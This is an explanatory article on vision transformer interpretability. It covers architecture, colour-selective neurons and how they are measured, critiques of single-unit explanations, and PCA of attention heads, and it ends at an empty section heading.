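# Specialised attention heads and neurons in vision transformers, and whether they recur across model sizes

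## How a vision transformer is built, and what it would mean for a part to recur

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which move information between patches, and neurons, which sit in a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and compute new values for each patch separately. Researchers who record the activity of these parts over many images find that some respond mainly to one visual property, such as a hue, an edge orientation or a position in the frame. If similar specialised parts appear in models with other sizes or training, researchers can apply some of what they learn from one network to others instead of starting again with every new model.

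The idea that separately trained networks develop the same parts is older than the vision transformer. "Convergent Learning" (Li et al., 2015) tested it by training convolutional networks of one design from different random starting weights and pairing their units by how closely their activations correlated. Some units had clear partners in the other network, some corresponded only as small groups, and some had no counterpart. "Zoom In" (Olah et al., 2020) turned the idea into a general claim, called universality, that similar features, connected by similar circuits, form across models and tasks. The paper described the claim as speculative, and its main evidence was a handful of features, such as curve detectors, found in several convolutional networks.

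### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that most later models keep. Its "Base" model with patches 16 pixels wide, ViT-B/16, divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token. This vector also has width 768 in ViT-B, but ViT-L maps the same 768 values to a vector of width 1,024. The model puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence to gather information about the whole image, then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens. These embeddings start with no information about the two-dimensional layout of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, neighbouring patches have similar embeddings, as do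 patches in the same row or column.

The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Block $\ell$ performs two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA stands for the block's attention heads together, and LN for layer normalisation, which gives each vector a standard mean and spread before it enters the heads or the MLP. The heads and the MLP each add their output to the existing token vectors. This running sum, with one vector per token, is called the residual stream. After the last block, the normalised class token is the image embedding, the vector a classifier uses to classify the image.

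For a single head, let $x$ be the normalised tokens, a table of 197 rows and 768 columns. The head projects them three times, to queries, keys and values of width 64:

$$q = xW_Q, \quad k = xW_K, \quad v = xW_V, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,v\,W_O$$

Row $i$ of $A$ has 197 positive weights that sum to one and set how much token $i$ takes from each token, including itself. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the values and $W_O$ determine what the head copies. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concatenate the outputs of the 12 heads and multiply them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into 12 slices of 64 rows gives the same result as a sum with one term per head, so we can ask what a single head adds to the stream. Heads in the same block can behave very differently. In the lowest blocks of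 the trained models, some heads spread their attention over most of the image, while others attend close to the patch they started from.

A neuron is simpler. Neuron $c$ at token $t$ has the activation

$$m_{t,c} = \mathrm{GELU}(w_c \cdot x_t + b_c)$$

where $x_t$ is now the normalised token at the MLP's input, $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned, and GELU is a smooth curve that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones almost unchanged. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by $m_{t,c}$, to the residual stream at that token. Each of the 3,072 neurons in a block therefore produces 196 numbers per photograph, one for each patch, and these form a coarse map of where in the picture the neuron responds. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use this definition, one coordinate of the hidden layer after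 the nonlinearity, when they compare neurons between models.

### What grows with size

Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the shapes of B, L and H. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives those of S and g. Multiplication gives the two columns of totals.

| Size | Blocks | Width | Heads per block | Width of a head | Neurons per block | Heads in total | Neurons in total |
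|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 12 | 384 | 6 | 64 | 1,536 | 72 | 18,432 |
| B | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 3,072 | 144 | 36,864 |
| L | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 | 384 | 98,304 |
| H | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 80 | 5,120 | 512 | 163,840 |
| g | 40 | 1,408 | 16 | 88 | 6,144 | 640 | 245,760 |

From S to g, the number of neurons rises about thirteenfold and the number of heads about ninefold. From L upwards, every block has 16 heads, so larger models have more heads only because they have more blocks. Each head is also wider in larger models. The number of tokens depends only on the image and patch sizes, not on model size. For the same image, 14-pixel patches give 256 patch tokens and 16-pixel patches give 196.

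Models with the same size letter can differ in shape. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) gives its ViT-g a width of 1,536 and 24 heads because those numbers suit the hardware better. The ViT-g in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a family of video models, keeps the width of 1,408 but has 22 heads. DINOv2's ViT-g also replaces the plain MLP with a gated version called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the token together. The smaller released models keep the plain MLP, so a "neuron" in the largest DINOv2 model is a different kind of object from a neuron in the others. The DINOv2 architecture table also lists 18 blocks for ViT-B, against 12 in the standard shape, so it is safer to count the blocks in the model itself when converting block numbers to relative depth (the block's position as a fraction of the total).

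### Why neurons have fixed axes and the residual stream does not

A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer with thousands of dimensions. There is a reason to study these coordinates rather than some other set of directions: the nonlinearity, GELU, acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating the hidden layer by a matrix $Q$ before GELU and undoing the rotation afterwards generally changes the result, so $Q^\top\mathrm{GELU}(Qa) \neq \mathrm{GELU}(a)$. The result stays the same if $Q$ only reorders the neurons. The neurons are therefore the hidden layer's preferred axes.

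Nothing comparable holds for the residual stream. Heads and MLPs read from it and write to it through matrices, so one can rotate every vector in the stream, build the opposite rotation into each reading matrix and the same rotation into each writing matrix, and get an identical output for every image. Layer normalisation complicates the argument a little, since it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and rescales each of them. Both operations are linear, however, and one can absorb them into the neighbouring matrices. What remains is a division by the vector's overall size, which rotation leaves alone. Coordinate 300 of the stream has no special standing as far as the function goes. (Training can still make some coordinates unusual, because common optimisers scale the step for each weight separately.)

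The choice of coordinates is also arbitrary inside a head. Applying the same rotation to queries and keys leaves every product $qk^\top$ unchanged, so a single coordinate of a query means little. This is one reason researchers describe heads using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most, regardless of the coordinates used.

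Even with preferred axes, a neuron may not represent just one feature. A model may have use for far more features than it has neurons, and it can store them in superposition, spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and those that respond to one coherent feature are called monosemantic. Dravid and colleagues argue that two networks can mix the same features in different ways, so a feature can exist in both even though no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

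A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each activation vector $a$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second, in this common version, keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a learned feature, which researchers can study in place of a neuron. The dictionary also depends on its own training, including the chosen size and penalty $\lambda$, so two models' dictionaries may fail to match because of how the dictionaries were trained rather than because the models differ.

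### Three senses of "the same part"

Researchers have to compare parts across models by what they do, because a label like "head 7 of block 3" identifies a part only within one model. The 12 heads of a ViT-B block can be put in any order without changing the function, and the random starting weights determine which order a model ends up with. Block 3 is also a quarter of the way through ViT-B but only an eighth of the way through ViT-L.

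One way to check whether a part recurs is to run the same images through both models and correlate the activations. Dravid and colleagues leave out the class token because it has no position in the image, and if the patch grids differ, they resample one model's activation map to fit the other's. Another way is to describe a part's role in words and look for that role in other models. Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, reports a "Corner Head" and an "Edges Head" in the first layer of a ViT, names that could apply to a head in any model. A third way is to compare how parts affect the model's output. Joseph copied the class-token output of one late head from one run into another (activation patching), and the model's answer changed from tabby cat to Border collie. These results are preliminary, and the post leaves open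 whether that head does the same for other images containing cats and dogs.

Suppose a neuron in block 4 of a ViT-B is selective for red, meaning its activation falls sharply when someone removes the red from a picture. A researcher who says this neuron "recurs" in ViT-L could mean any of three things.

The weakest sense in which a part can recur is that at least one part of ViT-L passes the same test for red. ViT-L has 98,304 neurons to search, so finding one that passes is not very surprising and should count for little unless the test is strict.

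A stronger claim is that the neuron in ViT-B has a match in ViT-L, a single neuron whose activations rise and fall with its own, patch by patch, over a large set of images. The first claim can be true without this one, because ViT-L might have one neuron for red objects, another for red backgrounds and a third for skin and brick, all selective for red but none a close match for the neuron in ViT-B. Dravid and colleagues use a strict version of this test, in which each neuron must be the other's closest match, and call the neurons that pass Rosetta Neurons.

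The third claim concerns whole populations. Two models have the same depth profile if selectivity for colour is distributed similarly over relative depth in both, for example with a peak about a third of the way through. They could have the same profile without any matching neurons, or have many matching neurons that sit at different relative depths.

All of these differ from colour being easy to read from a model's output. Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of the DINOv2 models. On photographs of vehicles in 15 colours, accuracy fell from 51.8% for ViT-S to 42.0% for ViT-g. On synthetic digits with ten well-separated hues, it rose from 84.1% to 96.0%. These accuracies describe the features as a whole, and could rise or fall while the number of red-selective neurons stayed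 the same.

### Training objectives, and the problem of distillation

Studies of these parts mostly use models trained with one of four objectives. In supervised classification, the model learns to predict labels that come with the images. CLIP trains an image model and a text model together, so that an image's embedding is closer to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions. OpenCLIP is an open family of such models. DINO uses no text or labels. It trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network on a different crop of the same image. The method is called "self-distillation" because the teacher is a running average of the student's own past weights. Masked autoencoding (MAE) hides most of the patches, 75% by default, and trains the model to fill in the missing pixels.

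Whether each size learned independently matters just as much for recurrence across sizes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their supervised models separately, but with slightly different settings. On JFT-300M, Google's in-house set of labelled images, ViT-B made 7 passes over the data, while ViT-H made 14 at a lower learning rate. The OpenCLIP sizes are usually treated as separate runs too, but models grouped under that name can have different origins. The largest model that Dravid and colleagues count under OpenCLIP is an EVA-02-CLIP model, and Oquab and colleagues list EVA-CLIP as a separate method with its own mixture of training data.

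DINOv2 is the main example of a family whose smaller models were distilled from its largest. Of the released models, Oquab and colleagues trained only the ViT-g from scratch. They made the S, B and L models by distillation in the ordinary sense, training each to reproduce the outputs of the finished, frozen ViT-g for the class token and the patch tokens. Pixio, the masked autoencoder family in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025), is similar, with four smaller models distilled from one with 5 billion parameters. According to the same paper, the DINOv3 model it uses for comparison, H+, was distilled from a 7-billion-parameter model.

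If a red-selective neuron in DINOv2's ViT-B matches one in its ViT-L, the two models may have developed it independently, or both may have it because they learned from the same teacher. It is hard to say how strong the teacher's influence is. The training loss compares only final outputs, so nothing directly forces a neuron in the middle of the student to copy one in the teacher. But a student trained to reproduce the teacher's output patch by patch probably computes similar things along the way. Oquab and colleagues also trained a ViT-L from scratch for comparison, which scored 84.5% on ImageNet, against 86.3% for the distilled ViT-L and 86.5% for the teacher. Comparing the neurons of the two ViT-L models would be the obvious way to measure what distillation contributes, but other differences between the models would confound the result. The model trained from scratch has SwiGLU layers where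 the distilled one has plain MLPs, and it was trained with a different learning rate and batch size.

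## Colour-selective neurons and how they are tested

To check whether a red-selective neuron in one model has a counterpart in another, researchers first need a way to find such neurons. They usually use the colour selectivity index, which Ivet Rafegas and Maria Vanrell defined in 2018 for convolutional networks, an older kind of image model that slides small learned filters across the picture. The early study *Color Representation in CNNs* took its general approach from physiology, where researchers score individual nerve cells by how selectively they respond to one feature.

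### The colour selectivity index

The calculation starts with a large set of photographs, usually ImageNet. A researcher runs them through the model, records how strongly one unit responds to each part of each picture, and keeps the patches that produce the highest activations. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, keep the top 100. The researcher then turns those patches grey, runs them through the model again and measures how much activation the unit has lost. *Planckian Jitter* (2022), a study of how random recolouring of training images affects a model's sensitivity to colour, gives the formula:

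$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w'_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the unit's activation for patch $j$ in colour, and $w'_j$ is its activation for the grey version. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, express each activation as a fraction of the highest value the unit reaches on any image. If a unit's top 100 patches average 0.8 on that scale in colour and 0.2 in grey, the sums are 80 and 20. The index is then 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, which means the unit loses three quarters of its activation in grey. Raw activations give the same index if both sums are divided by the same maximum, because the maximum cancels. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to both versions and 1 for a unit that does not respond to the grey version.

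*Planckian Jitter* classes a unit as highly colour-selective if its selectivity score is above 0.25 and as basically colour-blind if it is below 0.1. The upper threshold is lenient, since a unit can keep 70% of its activation when the image is grey and still count as highly colour-selective.

The choice of patches also affects the result. Researchers pick patches that activate the unit unusually strongly, so almost any alteration, including a blur or a change of contrast, is likely to lower the activation. A fair baseline would be the drop in activation from an alteration of similar size that leaves the colours alone. The index also misses units that colour suppresses. Such a unit responds most to patches with little colour, and turning those patches grey changes almost nothing, so its index stays near zero.

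Rafegas and colleagues use the name "color selectivity index" for a different quantity. They average a unit's top patches into a single image and apply PCA to the colours of its pixels. Their index is the angle between the first principal component and the dark-to-light axis, divided by 90 degrees. It describes what the top patches look like, but does not measure how the unit responds to grey versions of them. A unit whose top patches all show strawberries could score high even if it responded just as strongly to grey strawberries.

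### Sensitivity to colour and preference for a hue

A unit can respond less to an image in grey without favouring any particular colour. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, measured these two properties separately in the convolutional networks VGG-19 and AlexNet. They define colour sensitivity as the absolute difference between a unit's mean activation over a set of colour images and its mean over the grey versions, so the measure also catches units that respond more to grey. A unit counts as colour-sensitive if this difference exceeds two standard deviations for its layer.

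In each layer of VGG-19, about 7.1% of units passed, with small variations. The threshold changes from layer to layer, which weakens this result as evidence about depth. If the differences in a layer followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 4.6% of units would pass regardless of how large the differences were.

Engilberge and colleagues tested which colours the sensitive units responded to by using 100 plain images, each filled with one saturated hue, and plotting each unit's activation around the hue circle. Most curves had one or two peaks. One unit in a late layer responded to two separate colours, and another responded to almost every hue except one. Some colour-sensitive units did not respond to any of the plain images, presumably because they also need a shape or texture. A test with only plain colours would have missed those units, although colour affects their responses to photographs.

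### Colour neurons in CLIP

Arias and colleagues looked for colour neurons in CLIP. The image encoder they describe is ResNet-like, and therefore convolutional, so their results do not show what happens in the versions of CLIP that use vision transformers.

They plot the selectivity index for each block of layers and describe the overall share of colour-selective neurons as a bit lower than in networks trained to recognise objects. They suggest that learning to read text may have turned some colour-selective neurons into pattern-selective ones, but they do not test this. They also found that the hues the neurons respond to closely follow the distribution of hues in ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965. Some agreement is expected, since they determined each neuron's hue using patches from ImageNet.

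The study's behavioural experiment is a version of the Stroop test, in which a person has to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Arias and colleagues wrote 11 colour names in 10 other colours on 9 other backgrounds, with 500 variations of each combination, for a total of 495,000 images. They tried five sentences for CLIP to complete with a colour. With the most successful, "The word is written in {} font", CLIP chose the font colour in only 2.35% of cases, the written word in 59.53% and the background colour in 38.03%. On plain white backgrounds, it chose the font colour in 16.72% of cases and the written word in 81.11%.

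They then sorted the neurons by what the Stroop images that most activated them had in common. Colour neurons responded to a particular colour, whether it appeared in the letters or the background. Some neurons responded to any written word, and others to one colour name regardless of its ink. A smaller group, which they call multimodal, responded both to a colour and to its written name. Text-selective neurons were common, especially in the deepest layers, while multimodal neurons appeared in shallower layers. No word in the set appears in its own colour or on a background of that colour, so a neuron could not be classed as multimodal just because the word "red" and the colour red appeared together.

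A model with many word neurons and few multimodal colour neurons might well identify the written word instead of its colour. But Arias and colleagues did not silence the word neurons and repeat the Stroop test, so the connection between these neurons and CLIP's answers remains a hypothesis.

### Colour selectivity in DINOv2 and supervised features

Bianco applied a similar index to vision transformers, comparing DINOv2 with models trained on labels. His "neurons" are the coordinates of the final feature vector, not MLP neurons. They can take negative values, which did not arise with the original index. Bianco reports the ratio of grey to colour activation without subtracting it from one, so a low value means high selectivity. He calls a coordinate colour-selective if the ratio is below 0.25, which corresponds to an index above 0.75. This is much stricter than the threshold in *Planckian Jitter*,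 and the unit in the worked example would just miss it, with a ratio of exactly 0.25.

The images were handwritten digits, each coloured at random with one of ten hues. The index for each coordinate used the 1,000 images that activated it most. Bianco also checked whether each selective coordinate responded to one range of hues or to several.

| Model | Training | Coordinates | Colour-selective | Share of these with two or more hue ranges |
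|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet labels | 512 | 1.4% | 0% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 768 | 15.5% | 26.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 1,024 | 20.2% | 53.6% |
| ViT-B | Hashtags | 768 | 28.1% | 50.0% |
| ViT-L | Hashtags | 1,024 | 30.1% | 58.8% |
| ViT-H | Hashtags | 1,280 | 37.3% | 66.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | Self-supervised | 384 | 8.9% | 14.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Self-supervised | 768 | 10.2% | 14.1% |
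| DINOv2 ViT-L | Self-supervised | 1,024 | 12.1% | 24.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | Self-supervised | 1,536 | 9.0% | 30.4% |

Supervised ViTs have a larger share of colour-selective coordinates than DINOv2 models at every size where both exist. The share grows with size in the supervised models, while in DINOv2 it rises slightly up to ViT-L and then falls in ViT-g. Coordinates with two hue ranges become more common with size in both supervised and DINOv2 models. The two ranges usually lie on nearly opposite sides of the hue circle, averaging more than 135 degrees apart in every model except DINOv2 ViT-S. Colour jitter, the random recolouring that many self-supervised methods apply to training images, may partly explain the lower shares in DINOv2, but Bianco's comparison does not isolate its effect.

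Bianco connects the larger share of selective coordinates in supervised ViTs with their better results on colour tasks, but two of his own results are reasons to doubt that connection. ResNet-18 has only seven selective coordinates, yet it reached 54.6% accuracy on the photographs of vehicles in 15 colours, higher than any DINOv2 model. The share of selective coordinates also rose from DINOv2's ViT-S to its ViT-L, while accuracy on the same photographs fell by about ten percentage points.

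Counting coordinates is also a problem because the final vector comes from the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. A difference in counts between two models could reflect how colour information aligns with the axes as well as how much of it there is.

Bianco also used the index to alter DINOv2's features. He replaced the size of each non-selective coordinate with its square root, kept its sign and left the other coordinates unchanged. This raised ViT-g's accuracy on the 15 vehicle colours by 18 percentage points, to 60.3%. He first scales each feature vector to length one, so its coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and taking the square root of their sizes makes them larger. For example, 0.04 becomes 0.2. The change therefore enlarges the non-selective coordinates and evens out the differences between them, although Bianco describes it as a boost to colour selectivity. When searching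 for the best exponents, he also tried taking the square root of every coordinate. That setting did not perform best, so treating the two groups differently does seem to help, though it is unclear why.

### Units that respond to an object instead of its colour

Lemons are usually yellow, so a unit that responds to lemons will have yellow top patches even if their colour makes no difference to it. Turning the patches grey is meant to expose such a unit, because it should still respond to the lemon's shape. But some units depend on both colour and shape. Engilberge and colleagues found a unit in the last convolutional block of VGG-19 that peaked at yellow on the plain images, while its top photographs all came from one class and mostly showed yellow buses. Calling it a "yellow neuron" would be correct but would omit its response to buses.

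Grey images also carry information about colour. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) studied canonical colour, the colour an object typically has. They collected up to five images for each of 708 kinds of object, turned them grey and equalised the brightness so that it would not reveal the colour. They then trained linear classifiers on each layer's features, averaged over the patches, to predict which of ten colours the object usually has. They tested the classifiers on kinds of object that were not in the training data, so the classifiers could not just memorise that bananas are yellow.

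Classifiers using the best layers of five encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder, were right between 40.2% and 43.8% of the time, compared with 13.98% for always guessing the most common colour. Chen and colleagues also used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. Once these pictures were grey, the classifiers could still predict the object's typical colour but could not recover the unusual one. The remaining colour information therefore came from the object or from associated cues such as texture.

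This can distort the selectivity index in both directions. A unit that responds to the idea of yellow, including things the model recognises as typically yellow, may stay partly active when the picture turns grey, so the index would understate its connection with colour. The index can also overstate that connection, because recognition gets worse in grey images, as Chen and colleagues also found. For example, the summed activation of a unit that responds to lemons of any colour might fall from 80 to 50 just because the model recognises grey lemons less reliably. Its index would be 0.375, high enough to count as highly colour-selective in *Planckian Jitter*.

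Grey-image tests may be especially unreliable for comparing colour selectivity across model sizes. In the DINOv2 family, accuracy on the grey, equalised images rose from 41.8% for ViT-S to 43.8% for ViT-B, 46.0% for ViT-L and 48.0% for ViT-g. If larger models infer more about an object's usual colour from its shape and texture, their units could lose less activation when the image is grey and so appear less selective. Chen and colleagues probed whole layers, so nobody knows whether this affects individual units. The four DINOv2 models are also related by distillation, which makes them weak evidence for a general effect of size.

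A better test varies the object and the colour separately. A yellow-selective unit should respond to yellow things that are not lemons, and less to blue lemons than to yellow ones. *Color for object recognition* comes close to this for convolutional networks. It divides each of a unit's top patches into segments by colour, then changes the hue and strength of colour in each segment independently. It found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer, whereas Engilberge and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell with depth. The two studies measure different things, so their results for depth need not conflict, but combining them into a single curve would be a mistake. Bianco's coloured digits avoid the problem of typical colours because a handwritten 7 has none, but digits have little in common with the photographs the models were trained on.

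### The objection that single-unit explanations rest on intuition

Even a well-measured preference for red does not show that the model uses the neuron. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers too often draw conclusions about a network from an appealing picture of one neuron. They say this assumes that the picture represents the neuron's general behaviour, that the neuron has its own clearly defined role, and that it is typical of the network.

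As an example of a misleading picture, they describe a neuron that responds to random visual noise. A method that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a smooth grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates the neuron most. The image patches that most activate a unit can also mislead, though less severely, because they show only its strongest responses.

Leavitt and Morcos assess the assumption about a neuron's share of the work using experiments on class selectivity, meaning how much a neuron's response varies between classes of object. In 2018, Morcos and others removed single neurons and found that highly selective ones were no more important for accuracy than the rest, and perhaps less. Other researchers removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model and found that the model could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos also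 trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and found that they could reduce it without much harm, and sometimes with a gain in accuracy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) repeats their objection and adds that how interpretable units appear depends on the choice of axes. It also notes that neuroscientists did eventually establish a causal role for face-selective neurons in the brain, by damaging, silencing or stimulating them.

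These results do not settle the question for colour. A network that doesn't need neurons dedicated to ladybirds might still need some that respond to red, since that information can be used for many classes. Rafegas and colleagues found that turning ImageNet pictures grey raised the top-1 error of the convolutional network VGG-M from 27.50% to 51.12%, so colour mattered to that network. But because the experiment removed colour from the input, it doesn't show whether single neurons or combinations of neurons carried the information.

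Ablation, the usual test, also has limits. If twenty neurons respond to red, removing one may make no difference even though the group is essential. The network also learned with the neuron in place, so removing it afterwards cannot show whether training would have found another solution without it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore recommend testing predictions that could fail in a specific way. One such prediction is that removing a curve-selective neuron will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is for curves. They would then compare this drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a direction that also represents curves but is spread over many neurons. If removing the direction reduces accuracy more, the network relies more on the combination of neurons than on the single neuron.

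Some later work builds such checks into the method. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) first discards neurons that discriminate poorly between images, then proposes a concept for each remaining neuron and tests whether it holds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two sanity checks for the scores that researchers use to judge neuron descriptions.

### Five colour units and three criteria

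*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from the premise that researchers have reported colour-selective units for years without holding them to several explicit standards at once. It proposes three criteria for an interpretation of a unit: completeness, falsifiability and relevance.

The abstract names the criteria but does not define them. If the terms have their ordinary meanings, a complete interpretation would cover all of the unit's responses, including what suppresses it. A falsifiable one would predict responses that an experiment could contradict, and a relevant unit would affect what the model does. For example, "this neuron detects red" would be incomplete if the neuron also responded to cyan.

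The study combines four kinds of test:

- **Causal ablation** removes the unit's contribution and measures what changes in the model. This bears most directly on relevance.
- **Controlled synthetic stimuli** let researchers vary colour while keeping shape and texture fixed, or show colour with no object present. Engilberge and colleagues' plain hue images are a simple example.
- **Natural image categorisation** brings the interpretation back to photographs, where colours appear with the objects, shadows and textures that synthetic images leave out.
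- **Input-level interventions** change the picture itself. Turning a patch grey is one such change, and recolouring an object is another.

Together, these tests could resolve much of the ambiguity in the index. A unit that responds only to lemons should not respond to yellow images without lemons, and a unit that responds to yellow only in photographs should not respond to synthetic images. Ablation also tests whether the response has any effect. How well the study rules out these alternatives depends on details missing from the abstract, such as whether the interventions included objects in unusual colours.

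Five units passed all three criteria, spread over ResNet50, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32. The abstract describes excitatory units, which respond more when their colour is present; bimodal units, which respond to two separate ranges of colour; and inhibitory units, which respond less when their colour is present. Engilberge and colleagues had seen similar patterns in VGG-19, where some units responded to two colours or to everything except one. The inhibitory type is the most useful addition to the evidence from vision transformers, because a search based only on the colour selectivity index would tend to miss it. Bianco's classification would also miss it, because a coordinate whose activation rises when the colour disappears has a ratio above 1, which he counts as non-selective.

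The abstract does not give the layers or unit numbers of the five units, or the hues to which they respond. It also gives no effect sizes, so readers cannot judge from it whether ablation changed much of the model's behaviour or only a few predictions. The number of units screened to find these five is also missing. ViT-B and ViT-L, in their standard shapes, have a combined 135,168 MLP neurons. Five successes from ten candidates would suggest that rigorous descriptions are often possible, but five from thousands would suggest that they are rare. In a transformer, "unit" could mean either an MLP neuron or a coordinate of the residual stream.

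The study is good evidence that single-unit explanations can be tested properly. Leavitt and Morcos regard the mere existence of a selective neuron as weak evidence, but they give it more weight when there are strong reasons to doubt that such a neuron exists. Many researchers now have such doubts about single units, so even five careful examples are informative. The study does not show that these examples are typical, or that the models depend on single units more than on colour directions spread over many neurons.

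### What five units can show about recurrence

If each of the three models contributed at least one unit, the study supports recurrence only in the weakest sense, that all three contain a unit that passes a strict test for some kind of colour selectivity. This is more convincing than finding a high index in each model, because a unit has to pass several tests with different weaknesses. The result holds for a convolutional network as well as for transformers, so such units can form without attention.

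The result is less informative about particular roles. With five units in three models, at least one model contributed only one, so the study cannot have shown excitatory, bimodal and inhibitory units in every model. The abstract also does not indicate that any two units respond to the same colour. An excitatory unit for red in ViT-B/16 and an inhibitory unit for blue in ViT-L/32 would both be colour-selective, but they would have different roles.

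The abstract mentions no comparison of how the units respond to the same images, so it provides no evidence that they match. Five chosen units also cannot show how colour selectivity is distributed across layers. That requires a survey of whole layers, such as *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which found colour labels most prominent in the early layers of both ResNet50 and ViTs.

The two transformers differ in both model size and patch size. ViT-L/32 divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches, each covering four times the area of a patch in ViT-B/16. A small red object might fill a patch in ViT-B/16 but share one with green leaves in ViT-L/32, which could change how a unit responds to red even if the number of blocks and neurons made no difference. If both models have similar colour units, the similarity holds across both changes, but if their units differ, there is no way to tell which change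 was responsible. Adding ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 would separate the two effects, since researchers could then compare model sizes at a fixed patch size and patch sizes at a fixed model size. Each model would also need to be trained several times, because two models of the same size can differ just because they started from different random weights.

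## Principal components of queries and keys: heads that match patches by colour, orientation or position

An attention head is harder to test for colour than a neuron because it works on pairs of patches. Researchers look for directions in a head's queries and keys that separate patches by colour, orientation or position, often starting with PCA.

### PCA on four patches

PCA takes a set of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, such as the queries that one head produces for $n$ patches. It subtracts their mean $\bar{z}$, which centres the cloud of points on zero, and then computes the covariance matrix:

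$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - \bar{z})(z_i - \bar{z})^\top$$

Each entry on the diagonal of $C$ is the variance of one coordinate. An entry off the diagonal is positive if two coordinates tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions that $C$ stretches or shrinks without turning. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of each component is the variance of the data along that component. Dividing $\lambda_k$ by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the component's explained variance.

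Suppose a head's queries had only two coordinates. Two warm-coloured patches have the queries (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two cool-coloured ones have (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The mean is already zero. Each coordinate has a variance of (4 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and the covariance between them is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = 4.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = 0.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

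The first component points along (1, 1) and accounts for 4.5/5 = 90% of the variance. Both warm patches score 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 along it and both cool patches score −2.12, so it separates warm from cool perfectly. The second component has one warm and one cool patch on each side, so it carries no information about colour.

A researcher adds the labels "warm" and "cool" after PCA, by looking at the patches at each end of the component, and these labels can be wrong. If the two warm patches were also brighter than the cool ones, the numbers would be the same, and "bright against dim" would fit them just as well. Suppose a patch's score is $a \times \text{hue} + b \times \text{brightness}$, where hue is 1 for warm and −1 for cool, and brightness is 1 for bright and −1 for dim. From the four patches we could then work out only the sum, $a + b = 2.12$, and not how much hue and brightness each contribute.

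Adding dim warm patches and bright cool ones separates the effects of hue and brightness. If the dim warm patches score 1.52 on the same axis, then $a - b = 1.52$, which gives $a = 1.82$ and $b = 0.30$, and the axis mostly reflects hue. If they score −2.12, then $a = 0$ and the axis reflects only brightness. Photographs rarely have this balance, since a blue sky is usually bright and brown soil is usually dark.

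Researchers have used PCA to study vision transformers from the start. Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied it to the learned filters that turn pixels into patch tokens, and found that the leading components looked like plausible basic patterns for describing the fine structure inside a patch. But every head depends on those filters, so they cannot show how the heads differ.

### The colour heads in AttentionViz

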